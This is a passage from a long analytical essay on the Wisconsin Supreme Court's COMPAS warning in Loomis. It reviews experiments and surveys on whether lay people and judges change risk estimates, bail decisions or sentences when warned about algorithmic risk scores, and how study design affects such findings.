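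Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before using the tool. By that standard, Wisconsin should have tested the warning before relying on it.

### What the court could answer

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin could reply that its warning is vague because studies in California and New York had reached different conclusions about the accuracy of COMPAS. If the court had told judges exactly how much to discount the scores, they would probably have trusted that figure, and it could easily have been wrong for Wisconsin.

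The court could add that the warning does not work alone, since judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. This requirement addresses the worry about official pressure better than the worry about anchoring, because a judge who has unknowingly added a year because of the risk score can still give such reasons sincerely.

Perhaps the court's best answer to its critics is that they demand too much. The court wrote that it required the cautions partly "to ensure that undue weight is not given" to the scores. Judges can avoid giving undue weight without finding the perfect value of *w*. A warning would achieve something even if it restrained only those judges who would otherwise treat a score as decisive. The court was satisfied with Loomis's own sentencing by this measure, because it found that the judge had "essentially" given the score "little or no weight".

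### Why less reliance could mean more mistakes

An economist may see it as a sign of failure when a judge gives the score "little or no weight". On this view, the judge should have used the score if it was the better forecast.

The argument begins with bail, where US law makes the decision depend on a forecast. If an algorithm forecasts more accurately than judges, ignoring it means jailing more harmless people, releasing more dangerous ones, or both.

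One reply is that judges have information the algorithm lacks, because they see the defendant in court and hear from the lawyers. Economists usually assume that such private information improves a decision, but Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, argue that it can make a forecast worse. People give too much weight to vivid details, such as how much eye contact someone makes, and too little to duller facts, such as past behaviour. A judge may therefore be swayed by details that don't help predict what the defendant will do.

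The researchers tested this by training an algorithm to predict judges' decisions, rather than defendants' behaviour, from the recorded facts alone. This "predicted judge" decides as the real judge usually does for defendants with the same record, but cannot react to anything only the real judge can see. If that extra information is useful, the real judge should make better decisions than the predicted one. If the predicted judge does better, the real judge's reactions to the extra information made the decisions worse. A model averaged over many judges might do better merely because their individual quirks cancel out, so the researchers also built predicted versions of single judges.

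Judges can also depart from an algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient, which is a difference in values, not an error. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, remove this difference by comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose each would release 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released by the algorithm would miss court or be arrested again, compared with 15 of those released by the judge. Because both release the same number, the gap reflects the judge's errors in choosing whom to release, not strictness.

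The value of a warning therefore depends on which overrides it encourages. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call this the "override problem" and describe two cases. In one, the judge has information that would change the algorithm's forecast if the algorithm had it too. In the other, the judge draws the wrong conclusion from the information, and adding it to the algorithm would not change the forecast. A good warning would lead to more overrides of the first kind and fewer of the second. The Loomis warning uses the same words for every COMPAS score, so it cannot help a judge tell the two apart.

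Ludwig and Mullainathan give reasons to fear that the second kind is common. In one study they cite, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. The correlation between their predictions and what happened over the next 20 years was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Another study found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after an upset loss by the state university's football team. A score can steady judges whose moods affect their decisions because it is the same every day.

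Psychologists have also found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm still forecasts more accurately than people do, a pattern they call algorithm aversion. A judge who reads a list of a tool's faults, with no matching list of the faults of human judgement, might react the same way, so an accurate warning could mislead. This is an inference, since reading about possible errors differs from watching them happen.

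Even so, Ludwig and Mullainathan reject "mindlessly" following an algorithm as a goal, because a judge's wider view of a case sometimes reveals what the data miss. They also attribute many failures to badly built tools and report that a number of the tools in use are no more accurate than people. The objection therefore depends on the quality of the tool. It is most convincing for a well-tested algorithm at a bail hearing, and it needs more support when judges use COMPAS in sentencing.

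### The court's reply to the economists

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin called risk scores a "poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be, because a sentence has purposes that forecasts don't address. A judge can give a high-risk shoplifter a short sentence because the offence was minor, without having misjudged the risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept this point, and say that a tool for predicting reoffending suits bail better than sentencing because judges at sentencing also care about things like remorse and blame.

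The court could also dispute that COMPAS is the better forecaster. Wisconsin had no validation study, and Justice Abrahamson's opinion cites research in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. A judge can find all four in the file, so one who ignores the score might predict almost as well as one who uses it. The economists would answer that judges who have these facts still weigh them inconsistently.

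The court also could hardly keep known doubts about a tool from judges in the hope that they would trust it more, because it described the cautions as a way to avoid violating due process. The economists' argument is better understood as a case for adding the tool's record to the notice, along with a comparison to unaided judgement.

### Where the three views part

The sharpest factual disagreement is over how judges use scores when they get no warning. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that they will defer to the scores, while the economists worry that they override them too freely. Both could be right, since a judge might follow a high score at sentencing but ignore a recommendation to release at bail. Green holds that people defer to algorithms in some settings, but that judges in US courts often override them for the worse. He therefore agrees with the economists that judges are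 poor at correcting algorithms, but he concludes that governments should not adopt a tool that needs such correction, while the economists want better tools and judges who know when to trust them.

Another factual question is whether a general caution changes how judges use the scores and, if so, whether they discount inaccurate scores more than accurate ones. The court assumed they would. The comment doubts that much will change, and the economists' reasoning implies that discounting scores in the wrong cases would be worse than no change. It also matters whether COMPAS predicts better than a Wisconsin judge with the same file, because if it predicts worse, a judge who ignores it loses little accuracy.

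Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on these facts. The court wants a lawful sentence that fits the individual, and for that purpose it is enough that the score does not determine the sentence. The economists count mistaken releases and mistaken detentions, so they would reject a warning that preserved the judge's discretion but increased both. Green asks whether the state should have given the judge the score at all, and a moderately effective warning could make that question easier to avoid.

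## The experiment that tested the Wisconsin warning

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin expected its cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a COMPAS score. Critics expected the cautions to change too little, or to make judges reject good forecasts. Researchers at two Max Planck institutes in Germany have since run two relevant experiments, both with members of the public instead of judges. In 2019, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured how much a tool's advice changes people's predictions. In 2021, two of them ran the second experiment, which included the court's warning.

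### How people used the advice in 2019

The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and selected those who said they had served on a jury. The main study had 103 participants. Each read short descriptions of the 50 Broward County defendants, which gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. After each description, the participant predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The participant then saw the tool's prediction, with a note that the tool was right for 68 percent of defendants, and answered both questions again.

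This produced 5,150 pairs of answers. Participants changed their prediction in 390 of them, or 7.6 percent, switching to the tool's prediction 340 times and away from it 50 times. One reason for the low figure is that participants already agreed with the tool in 71.7 percent of cases. When they disagreed, they switched to its prediction 23 percent of the time, or in about three cases out of 50 for the average participant. Accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, but participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the tool every time.

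The published counts can be used to calculate how well participants chose which advice to follow. Over all 5,150 answers, the tool was right 3,502 times, and participants were right about 3,100 times before they saw its advice. The difference must come from the 1,458 cases where participants' first answers differed from the tool's, so the tool was right in about 930 of those, or 64 percent. If participants had changed the same number of these answers at random, they would have gained about 74 correct answers. They gained about 72, so they were no more likely to switch to the tool's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

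Participants had some sense of where the tool was unreliable. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants' final answers differed from the tool's predictions more often when the defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of the scale, where prediction is hardest. But participants did not become more selective when they changed their minds, perhaps because each description contained only a few facts. A judge who hears from lawyers on both sides might have a better chance of catching a mistake.

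Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that the advice had more effect when it favoured the defendant. Participants changed their answer in 8.45 percent of cases when the tool predicted no new offence, and in 5.7 percent when it predicted one. But they also had more opportunities to change their answers in the defendant's favour, because they initially disagreed with 33 percent of the tool's predictions of no new offence and only 19 percent of its predictions of a new one. Seeing the advice reduced disagreement by 18 percent when the tool predicted no new offence and by 26 percent when it predicted one. So among people who disagreed with the tool, a prediction of a new offence was, if anything, more persuasive.

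The advice also affected people who kept their first prediction. Final confidence was about one point higher on the seven-point scale when the advice matched a participant's first prediction than when it differed.

The researchers suggested that people may have read the 68 percent figure as a hint not to take the advice seriously. They also said the Wisconsin court had required judges to receive such information, but the court's notice contains no accuracy figure. The 2019 participants therefore got a more specific caution than Wisconsin judges do, and got it with every case. Because nobody saw the advice without the figure, the study cannot show whether the figure had any effect.

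### Feedback and payment

People might ignore advice because they have never seen how good it is. To check this, the researchers told 100 new participants, in five groups of 20, the actual outcome after every case. One group saw the cases in random order. The other four began with mostly correct advice, mostly wrong advice, mostly predictions of a new offence or mostly predictions of none. Neither the feedback nor the order of the cases had a significant effect on how often people changed their answers. However, no judge gets feedback this quickly or completely.

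Another 100 participants, also in groups of 20, could earn or lose money on each case. The table compares them with the unpaid participants in the main study.

| Payment for each case | Predictions changed after advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| Gain 20p if right, lose 20p if wrong | 7.4% | 59.6% |
| Gain 20p if right, lose 50p for wrongly predicting a new offence and 10p for missing one | 6.0% | 61.1% |
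| Gain 20p if right, lose 10p for wrongly predicting a new offence and 50p for missing one | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| Gain 10p for agreeing with the tool; for disagreeing, gain 50p if right and lose 20p if wrong | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| Gain 10p for agreeing with the tool; for disagreeing, gain 20p if right and lose 50p if wrong | 15.5% | 64.5% |

Only the last two schemes, which paid participants for agreeing with the tool, significantly changed how participants responded to its advice. Participants did notice the other payments. Those who stood to lose 50p for missing a reoffender predicted more new offences even before they saw the advice, and those with the opposite incentive predicted fewer.

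The last scheme made disagreement so expensive that a participant who wanted to earn as much as possible should have overruled the tool only when at least 86 percent sure it was wrong. This group had the highest accuracy, as expected when people defer more to a tool that predicts better than they do. In the scheme above it, the threshold was 43 percent, so even someone who thought the tool was slightly more likely to be right than wrong could expect to earn more by overruling it. People in that scheme still changed their answers almost twice as often as the unpaid group, although this count includes changes away from the advice.

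With only 20 people in each group, the results are less informative for the schemes that showed no effect. For the scheme that simply rewarded right answers, the margin of error around the 7.4 percent figure runs from about 4 to 11 percent. Paying for accuracy could have cut the use of advice by half or raised it by almost half, and a study this small could easily have missed the change.

### The court's warning and its variations

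Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) then tested the Wisconsin warning itself in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. The study had 878 participants, according to a summary of the same title by Max Planck Law, a network of research institutes. All were US lay people with jury experience, and they again judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. This time they estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail, so the researchers could see whether a warning changed their beliefs, their decisions, or both.

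With the court's wording, participants changed their risk estimates and their confidence but not their bail decisions. They also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the test to address the obvious explanations. People might not have understood the legal language, so one version put the warning in plain words. Another added that the tool's predictions were not very accurate. In the basic design, participants decided each case before they saw the prediction and might have been reluctant to change their decision, so another version left out the initial decision. In case participants thought too little was at stake, the researchers also included more defendants charged with violent crimes, and paired these cases with predictions of either any new crime or a violent one. Finally, they gave participants feedback and paid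 them for being right, first with ordinary warnings and then with strong graphical ones.

| Version | Risk estimates and confidence | Bail decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's wording | Changed | No change | No better |
| Plain language | Changed | No change | No better |
| Added information about the tool's low accuracy | Changed | No change | No better |
| No decision before seeing the prediction | – | No change | – |
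| More violent cases | Changed | No change | No better |
| Feedback and payment | – | Small, weakly significant effect | – |
| Feedback, payment and graphical warnings | – | Less likely to follow the advice | Rejected advice more when it was closer to the truth |

A dash marks an outcome for which Max Planck Law gives no separate result. "Weakly significant" usually means that, if the treatment did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The conventional limit for calling a result significant is 5 percent.

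The results partly support the *Harvard Law Review* comment, which predicted that the warning would not make judges meaningfully sceptical. Participants' estimates and confidence moved, so they did become more doubtful or at least reconsidered, but the comment was right that this would not change their decisions. The comment attributed the warning's weakness to its failure to convey how serious the tool's problems are. The results give less support to that explanation, because telling people about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference.

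That does not fully answer the comment, because a statement about overall accuracy gives little help with a particular case. Someone who learns that a tool is right two times out of three still does not know whether it is right about this defendant. Rearrest rates for each score level would be more informative.

### Why beliefs can change while decisions do not

A yes-or-no decision can stay the same when the estimate behind it changes, because most changes do not cross the line between bail and jail. The unchanged decisions therefore do not necessarily mean that participants took in the warning and then failed to act on it.

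Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever they estimate the risk to be above 50 percent, and their estimates for the fifty defendants are spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent. If a warning lowers every estimate by 4 points, the decision changes only for defendants originally estimated at between 50 and 54 percent, which is 5 percent of cases, or two or three defendants. A warning might instead make the participant give less weight to both high and low scores, so that some estimates fall below 50 percent and others rise above it. The number of defendants granted bail could then stay the same even though individual decisions changed.

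Yes-or-no answers also contain less information than estimates on a scale. When researchers split a bell-shaped measure in the middle and record only which side each answer falls on, they lose about 36 percent of the information. They then need at least 50 percent more participants to detect the same change. An experiment can therefore find a clear effect on estimates and none on decisions, even if every participant acts consistently on their beliefs.

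Lower confidence affects such a choice even less, because a less certain participant still has to choose between bail and jail. If doubt led real judges to seek more information, the experiment would not detect that benefit.

The less flattering explanation is still possible. Professionals also appear to doubt algorithms and use them anyway. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Respondents said they were sceptical of algorithms, but when they forecast future offences, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. Their choices in a specific task didn't match their general attitude, whereas Engel and Grgić-Hlača found a gap between a person's estimate for a defendant and their decision about the same defendant.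 Both findings suggest that it is easier to get people to express doubt than to act on it.

Which explanation is correct matters for improving the warning, even if it makes little difference to a defendant who gets the same decision either way. If estimates moved too little to change decisions, a stronger warning might work. But it would not solve the problem if people set their doubts aside when they decide.

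### When a stronger warning made matters worse

When Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried a stronger warning, combining graphical warnings with feedback and payment, participants became less likely to follow the tool's advice. But the advice they now rejected tended to be more accurate.

The 2019 figures help show how harmful this could be. At the 2019 rates, if a person disagreed with the tool in 100 cases, the tool would be right in 64 and the person would give way in 23.

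- With no warning, and no skill at telling good advice from bad, the person switches to a right answer about 15 times and to a wrong one about 8 times. The gain is 7 correct answers.
- If a warning makes the person give way in only 13 cases, still chosen blindly, the gain falls to about 3.
- If the ten refusals are all cases where the tool was right, the person switches to a right answer 5 times and to a wrong one 8 times. The person now does worse than with no tool at all.

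The 2021 result pointed toward the third outcome, although the real effect may have been less extreme. Engel (2022) discusses the same finding in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on how judges decide, and reports that people warned this way followed the machine when it was wrong and their own first assessment had been right. Engel also writes that participants "largely ignore" the court's warnings, which fairly describes their decisions but not their estimates.

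The graphical warnings reduced reliance in the wrong cases, as the economists' argument implied they would. This also weakens the court's reply that a warning succeeds if it merely stops people from giving a score too much weight, because these warnings worked by that standard.

This finding is not yet a good basis for policy because it comes from one of many versions of the experiment. If a study makes eight independent comparisons and there is no real effect, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level. The comparisons here were not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but a single striking result among so many still needs to be replicated.

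It is also hard to say which component was responsible. Feedback and payment alone had a weakly significant effect, and adding graphics made it significant. That does not show that the graphics made a significant difference, because a very small increase can move an effect past the 5 percent threshold. Testing the graphics' contribution requires comparing the two versions directly. No court pays judges for correct forecasts or tells them the outcome after each case, so a graphical warning in a presentence report might have no effect on decisions.

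### How much the unchanged decisions prove

The warning may have had little reliance to reduce. In 2019, the average participant switched to the tool's answer in about three cases out of 50, and advice improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Even a warning that made people ignore the tool entirely would have changed only those few answers. If advice had as little influence in 2021, the unchanged bail decisions are weaker evidence about the warning's effect than they seem.

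Two of the 2021 results are reasons not to dismiss the experiment on these grounds. Participants' risk estimates and confidence changed, so they had read the warning and were using the prediction to some extent. The combination of graphics, feedback and payment also reduced how often people followed the advice, so they had relied on it enough for the researchers to detect a drop. Still, the ordinary warning would have been tested more fairly in a setting where the tool strongly influences decisions. Such settings may exist. In an experiment with 2,140 lay people, Green and Chen (2020) found that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk in simulated government decisions.

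Sample size is the other concern. A total of 878 people is large for this kind of research, but the chance of detecting an effect depends on how many people saw each version. In the 2019 data, participants changed their answers 7.6 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. By a rough calculation from those figures, researchers would need about 70 people in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved the rate, and nearly 300 in each for one that cut it by a quarter.

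The study had 878 participants, slightly too few for even three groups of 300, and it compared many more than three versions. If different people took part in each version, the experiment could probably have detected a large effect of a warning in any one of them but could have missed a modest one. The versions support one another, because a strong effect would be unlikely to go undetected in the court's wording, in plain language and in the violent cases alike. The safest conclusion is that the warning had no large effect on bail decisions by lay people who were not relying on the tool very much.

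It is easier to accept that the warnings did not improve accuracy. When participants in the 2019 study changed their minds after seeing the tool's advice, they were no better than chance at picking the cases where the tool was right. The court's cautions are the same for every defendant, so they don't help people identify those cases.

### Bail is not sentencing

Wisconsin requires the warning at sentencing, but the experiment tested it on bail decisions. There are arguments for expecting either a smaller or a larger effect at sentencing.

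The effect could be smaller because a sentence also depends on how serious the crime was, so a judge who lowers an estimate of risk may still not change the sentence.

The warning's effect could be larger on sentences than on bail decisions because prison terms come in months and years. A bail decision changes only if the risk estimate crosses a threshold, but a judge setting the length of a sentence can respond to any change in the estimate. If a judge adds one month for every 5 points of estimated risk, lowering the estimate by 10 points shortens the sentence by two months. A warning that changed estimates but not bail decisions in the experiment could therefore still change sentences. We can't tell from these results whether it would, because participants did not choose sentences.

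A bail experiment can test the effect of the notice's cautions about accuracy, but it cannot show whether judges obey the limits on using a score at sentencing. It also does not recreate the judge's duty to explain which other factors support the sentence.

The accuracy results also involve a mismatch, because participants decided on bail but the researchers checked their answers against new offences over the next two years. Many defendants' cases will end well before that. If a defendant released on bail commits a crime twenty months later, after the case is over, that does not show that granting bail was a mistake. The two-year period is more suitable for judging long-term risk, as a court does at sentencing.

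All of this assumes that judges would respond to the warning as lay people do, and that is far from certain.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2021 experiment. Grgić-Hlača's publication list, which runs to November 2022, includes none. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to advice from AI.

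A repeat of the experiment should use different cases as well as different people. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that many experiments on risk scores draw on the Broward County data that ProPublica published. If several of these experiments reach the same result, part of the reason may be that their defendants all came from one Florida county.

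Research on expert witnesses offers some indirect support and suggests that people can either ignore a caution or exaggerate it. Engel cites a study in which stating the limits of an expert's findings had no measurable effect on how much weight people gave them. In another, an expert testified that the evidence weakly supported a claim, and people misread this as evidence against the claim.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, though from a very different task. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice that was always wrong for one type of sample, in which the cells were split 40 to 60. In the first of three experiments, the researchers told some of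 the 175 students that 20 percent of the advice was wrong, told others that 80 percent was correct, and gave the rest no information about accuracy.

As the task went on, students without this information followed the wrong advice more and more often, while those told about the 20 percent error rate stayed cautious. By the second half of the assisted task, the two groups differed significantly. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy. The first experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because students told "20 percent wrong" did not differ significantly from those told "80 percent correct".

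A general warning that AI can make mistakes also helped in the second experiment. In the third, people who received AI advice with a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

The students' beliefs again did not predict their behaviour well. The students given no accuracy information came closest when asked how often the AI had been wrong, guessing 22 percent when the true figure was 17 percent. But they were also the group most influenced by the AI's mistakes.

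A simple warning changed decisions in these experiments, so the unchanged bail decisions in 2021 do not show that warnings never work. But the students could check the advice by looking at the picture, and they had practised the task until they could do it well without help. Participants in the bail experiments could not check a forecast, because the outcome would not be known for two years.

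## Whether results from lay people hold for judges

The 2021 experiment on the Wisconsin warning recruited members of the public, so its results are evidence about courts only if judges respond in a similar way. A direct test would give sitting judges the same cases with and without the warning. Two surveys of the research mention no such experiment, though one of them, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review, does not aim to be exhaustive. The other, by Engel, cites only the 2021 experiment for the Wisconsin warning. The evidence about judges is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on how they use risk scores and on whether they can disregard information that the law forbids them to use.

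### The argument over lay participants

Engel defends simplified experiments, arguing that their simplicity makes them informative. If two groups differ only in whether they saw a warning, the warning must explain any difference in their decisions. Lay people are also much easier to recruit than judges. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020) invited 2,450 judges to an online study for *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, and only 9.2 percent responded. Lay people can take on parts of a judge's role too, such as deciding on behalf of others. Engel reports that people randomly assigned to do this in an experiment try to do it well, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off.

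Another argument for lay participants is that judges differ in their experience with risk tools. This makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them, because random assignment spreads experienced judges evenly across the groups, on average. A judge who has read COMPAS reports for years, for example, may already know the cautions and ignore them, which could hide their effect on a judge who has never seen a score. Jonnson and Viljoen left the tool in their experiment unnamed partly because some judges would know a particular tool better than others. But Wisconsin judges do have this experience, so an experiment that leaves it out is less like the courts that use the warning.

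Critics of lay samples point out that judges have legal training, decide many similar cases, answer to the public and must give reasons. Some of these differences seem to matter. Engel cites an experiment in which judges who had to spell out their reasons before deciding showed less bias, and another in which the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate. But judges can use reasons to justify a decision that a bias has already shaped. The Wisconsin ruling requires judges to explain what besides the risk score supports the sentence, but it does not require them to work out that explanation before choosing the sentence.

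Direct comparisons of judges and lay people give mixed results. In one study that Engel cites, judges kept their views on controversial policies out of their decisions, while lay people did not. In another, judges, lawyers and mock jurors all failed to take account of how reliable and valid an expert's psychological evidence was. The second study is closer to the Loomis warning, which is also meant to make judges adjust for doubts about validity.

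### The same score for a poor and a rich defendant

Judges respond to risk scores, but not always in the direction one would expect. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four randomly assigned versions of the case, which differed only in the defendant's background and whether the file included risk assessment information. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. The table gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison, according to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

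| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Construction labourer | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Computer technician | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The information made custody about 15 points more likely for the labourer and about 15 points less likely for the technician. Averaged over both men, the custody rate was about 53 percent with or without the information, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

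Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can lower a sentence by making a past crime seem less blameworthy, or raise it by making a future crime seem more likely. Risk information may have shifted the judges' attention from blame to the risk of future crime. In Green and Chen's experiment, scores changed how much weight lay people gave to risk, which suggests a similar process, although the tasks were different.

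With about 85 judges for each version, each 15-point change has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the reversal is better established than the size of either change. Skeem and colleagues chose a case on the border between probation and custody, where a judge's impressions can matter most. They expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

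If a warning made judges ignore this information completely, the labourer would be less likely to go to jail and the technician more likely. But judges may not be able to ignore it. Skeem and colleagues caution that a score could influence how judges interpret the rest of the file even when they explicitly reject the score. The five cautions in the Loomis warning do not address this problem because they describe the tool, not how judges react to it.

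### When a rating adds little

Jonnson and Viljoen found smaller effects. They gave 139 judges, nearly all American, a short account of an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft and had either many risk factors or few. Some accounts included a matching "high" or "low" rating from a risk assessment tool, and the others mentioned no tool.

For the high-risk boy, 56 percent of judges recommended a restrictive placement when they saw the rating and 49 percent when they did not, a negligible difference in a study of this size. The rating had more influence on the kind of programme they recommended. When they saw it, 96 percent recommended an intensive programme, compared with 79 percent when they did not, and their recommendations agreed more closely. The rating made no clear difference for the low-risk boy.

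The judges could probably tell the boy's risk level from the description, so the rating would have had little influence for a warning to reduce, as with the lay participants in 2019. Jonnson and Viljoen could also have missed small effects, since their four groups had only 28 to 45 judges each.

Many judges may already share the doubts in the Loomis warning. In the survey that accompanied the experiment, about half of the judges said a tool's results deserve less weight than a clinician's opinion. When Jonnson and Viljoen asked for comments, the most common criticism concerned validity. One judge worried about having to "blindly rely on the scientific accuracy of the assessor". Judges may therefore learn less from a general warning than lay participants do.

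Judges also do not always read carefully. Of the 170 who completed the survey, 31 failed at least one of two checks of their attention to the case, so Jonnson and Viljoen excluded them from the experiment. These judges had volunteered to take part, and the case was short. A judge with a full day of hearings could easily skim a standard paragraph in a long presentence report.

### Telling judges to disregard what they know

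The nearest evidence on whether judges can follow a caution comes from *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005). The researchers tested 265 sitting judges at five training conferences, using seven invented cases. In each case, some judges decided without seeing a piece of information that the law forbids them to use. Others saw it and either read a reminder of the rule or had to rule themselves on whether it could be used.

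In the case most like a written warning, judges set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident, after settlement talks had failed. Some judges had learned during the talks how much the teacher demanded, and the text reminded them that settlement discussions are not admissible evidence. Judges who saw a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000 on average, while those who saw no figure awarded $1.4 million. In a separate comparison, a demand for $10 million raised the average award from $808,000 to $2.2 million. A few very large awards inflate these averages, but the medians moved in the same directions. The median fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one.

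The table shows the other six cases. Where judges could choose to admit the information, the last column counts only those who excluded it.

| Forbidden information | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Alleged victim's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Median damages | $500,000 | $400,000 |
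| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a police search | Found grounds for the search | 24% | 28% |
| Confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, and the difference for old convictions is only weakly significant. In the other three cases, the information clearly influenced judges who had themselves ruled it inadmissible.

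The sentencing case involved only 28 federal judges, but it shows how such an influence can escape notice. After prosecutors promised not to use what he said against him, the defendant admitted that he had helped make methamphetamine and that a 15-year-old had tried out the batches. Thirteen of the 15 judges who learned this refused to count it. Even so, only six of those 13 gave the minimum sentence of 78 months, compared with all but one of the judges who had not learned of the admission. The resulting average of 85.9 months was within the normal range of 78 to 97 months, so a judge could have justified such a sentence without mentioning the admission.

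Legal experience did not seem to help the judges disregard the information. In most of the cases, Wistrich and colleagues checked whether judges with more years on the bench were better at it and found no significant sign that they were. They also describe an earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos, in which evidence that judges should have ignored affected them about as much as it affected adults eligible for jury service.

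### How far this applies to the Loomis warning

In these experiments, a caution did not remove the influence of forbidden information, but it may have reduced it. The experiments could not test this because no group saw the information without a reminder or a ruling. Without the reminder, the $10 million demand might have raised the awards even more.

Under the Loomis warning, judges also have a different task, because they decide how much weight to give the score. That may be harder than ignoring it, but it may be easier in another respect, because the warning gives judges reasons to think the score may be wrong. Wistrich and colleagues concluded from a review of earlier research that people are most likely to succeed in disregarding information when something has cast doubt on its credibility. By contrast, the law excludes settlement demands and talks with lawyers mainly to encourage frankness,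 even when the information is relevant. The same review found that people are worse at disregarding information when they have other demanding mental work to do at the same time, as judges at sentencing usually do.

Wistrich and colleagues tentatively suggest that judges disregarded the information in the two cases because wrongly approving a search or convicting a defendant is likely to lead to an appeal, and perhaps a reversal. Appeal courts rarely overturn damages or a sentence within the normal range. If this explanation is right, the critics of lay samples are correct that accountability matters. But accountability would do very little to make the warning more effective in Wisconsin, where the appeals by Loomis and Baier show how hard it is to challenge a judge's use of a score.

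The explanation rests on only seven cases, and the two apparent successes may be only partial. The search experiment had an 87 percent chance of detecting a 30-point effect but only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 10-point one.

### How a study's design can change its result

An experiment with real judges can still mislead if its design affects how much they rely on the tool. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that design can change what they call responsiveness, the probability that a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it anyway. Most researchers treat responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu argue that it may rise when more of a judge's cases come with a score, because people like to decide all their cases in the same way. It may fall when the tool labels many people high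 risk, because a judge can respond to only so many such labels, or when the judge sees the tool make mistakes.

Suppose a judge follows a share 0.2 + 0.4*s* of the recommendations they disagree with, where *s* is the share of past cases that came with a score. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases would follow 40 percent of those recommendations, and one who sees scores in every case would follow 60 percent. If following the tool every time would raise the detention rate by 10 points, an experiment would measure an effect of 4 points with the first judge and 6 with the second. Courts that adopt a tool normally show its scores in every case, so an experiment that showed them in only half would underestimate the effect. If seeing too many high-risk labels made judges stop responding, the same experiment would overestimate it.

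Raji and Liu apply this to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw PSA scores only for even-numbered cases. The trial's researchers had checked whether seeing a score in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the check changed the order of the cases but not the share that had a score, so it could not detect an influence that depends on that share. In their simulations with the trial's data, spreading the scores differently across judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.

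Raji and Liu programmed how these simulated judges behave, so the results show how much a study's design could matter if the argument is right, but not whether real judges behave this way. The idea that judges lose trust after seeing errors fits courts least well, because judges often decide the next case before learning how the last one turned out. The small feedback groups in the 2019 experiment also don't support this idea, since early mistakes by the tool had no significant effect on how often lay people changed their answers.

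The argument about exposure matters more for testing a warning. A judge who reads the warning in one case may remember it in the next, so researchers could not simply attach it to half of each judge's cases and compare the two halves. They would have to show it to some judges in every case and to others in none, which requires many more judges. They would also have to follow those judges long enough to see whether the judges stop noticing the warning after many readings.

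## Whether courts follow risk scores too much or too little

A warning can make judges rely less on a risk score only if they already rely on it. Researchers have measured that reliance in several US courts and found it small on average. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. But several studies found large effects on some defendants despite the small average.

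### The trial in Dane County

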